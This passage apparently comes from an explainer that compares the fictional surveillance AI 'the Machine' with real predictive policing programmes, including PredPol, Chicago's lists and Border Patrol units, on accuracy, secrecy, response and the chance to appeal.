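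The United States has no national ban on predictive policing, but some early users have abandoned it. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. Meanwhile, Watford's *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (2026) reports that police departments have taken up AI for other work, such as drafting reports and searching body-camera footage. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) calls predictive policing one of the most frequently misunderstood strategies in its series. Part of the confusion arises because people use the term for both maps of car thefts and secret files on individual drivers.

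In September 2026 Techdirt described an investigation in which the news site 404 Media found that the US Border Patrol runs secretive predictive policing units. The units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass intelligence to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. The stop looks routine to the driver. This is much closer to the Machine than PredPol was, since the Machine also reads people's payments and hides where its relevant numbers come from. But the units lack the Machine's record of being right, and the published account doesn't include how many of the drivers had done anything wrong.

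### Beside the Machine

| | The Machine | PredPol's boxes | Chicago's first list | READI Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Almost always right, because the writers say so | Caught 10% of the relevant crimes in Plainfield | Included 3 of 405 murder victims | About 11 shootings or killings per 100 men without the programme |
| Secrecy | Hardly anyone knows it exists | The public could know about the software, but seldom saw the boxes | People could learn they were on it from a visit | The men knew they had an offer |
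| Response | Reese investigates, or the government kills | A patrol | Whatever the district chose | A job and therapy |
| Appeal | None for the person named | Residents could complain to the city | No clear way to get off the list | A man could say no |

The real systems do badly on the first row, and people know this only because, on the other rows, those systems were less secret than the Machine. The Markup found Plainfield's predictions on an unsecured server that the Los Angeles police had linked to, then got the crime reports through a public records request. Chicago let RAND researchers compare its list with a year of shootings. In both cases outsiders could compare the forecasts with what happened, whereas the people the Machine watches would first have to learn that there were forecasts to check.
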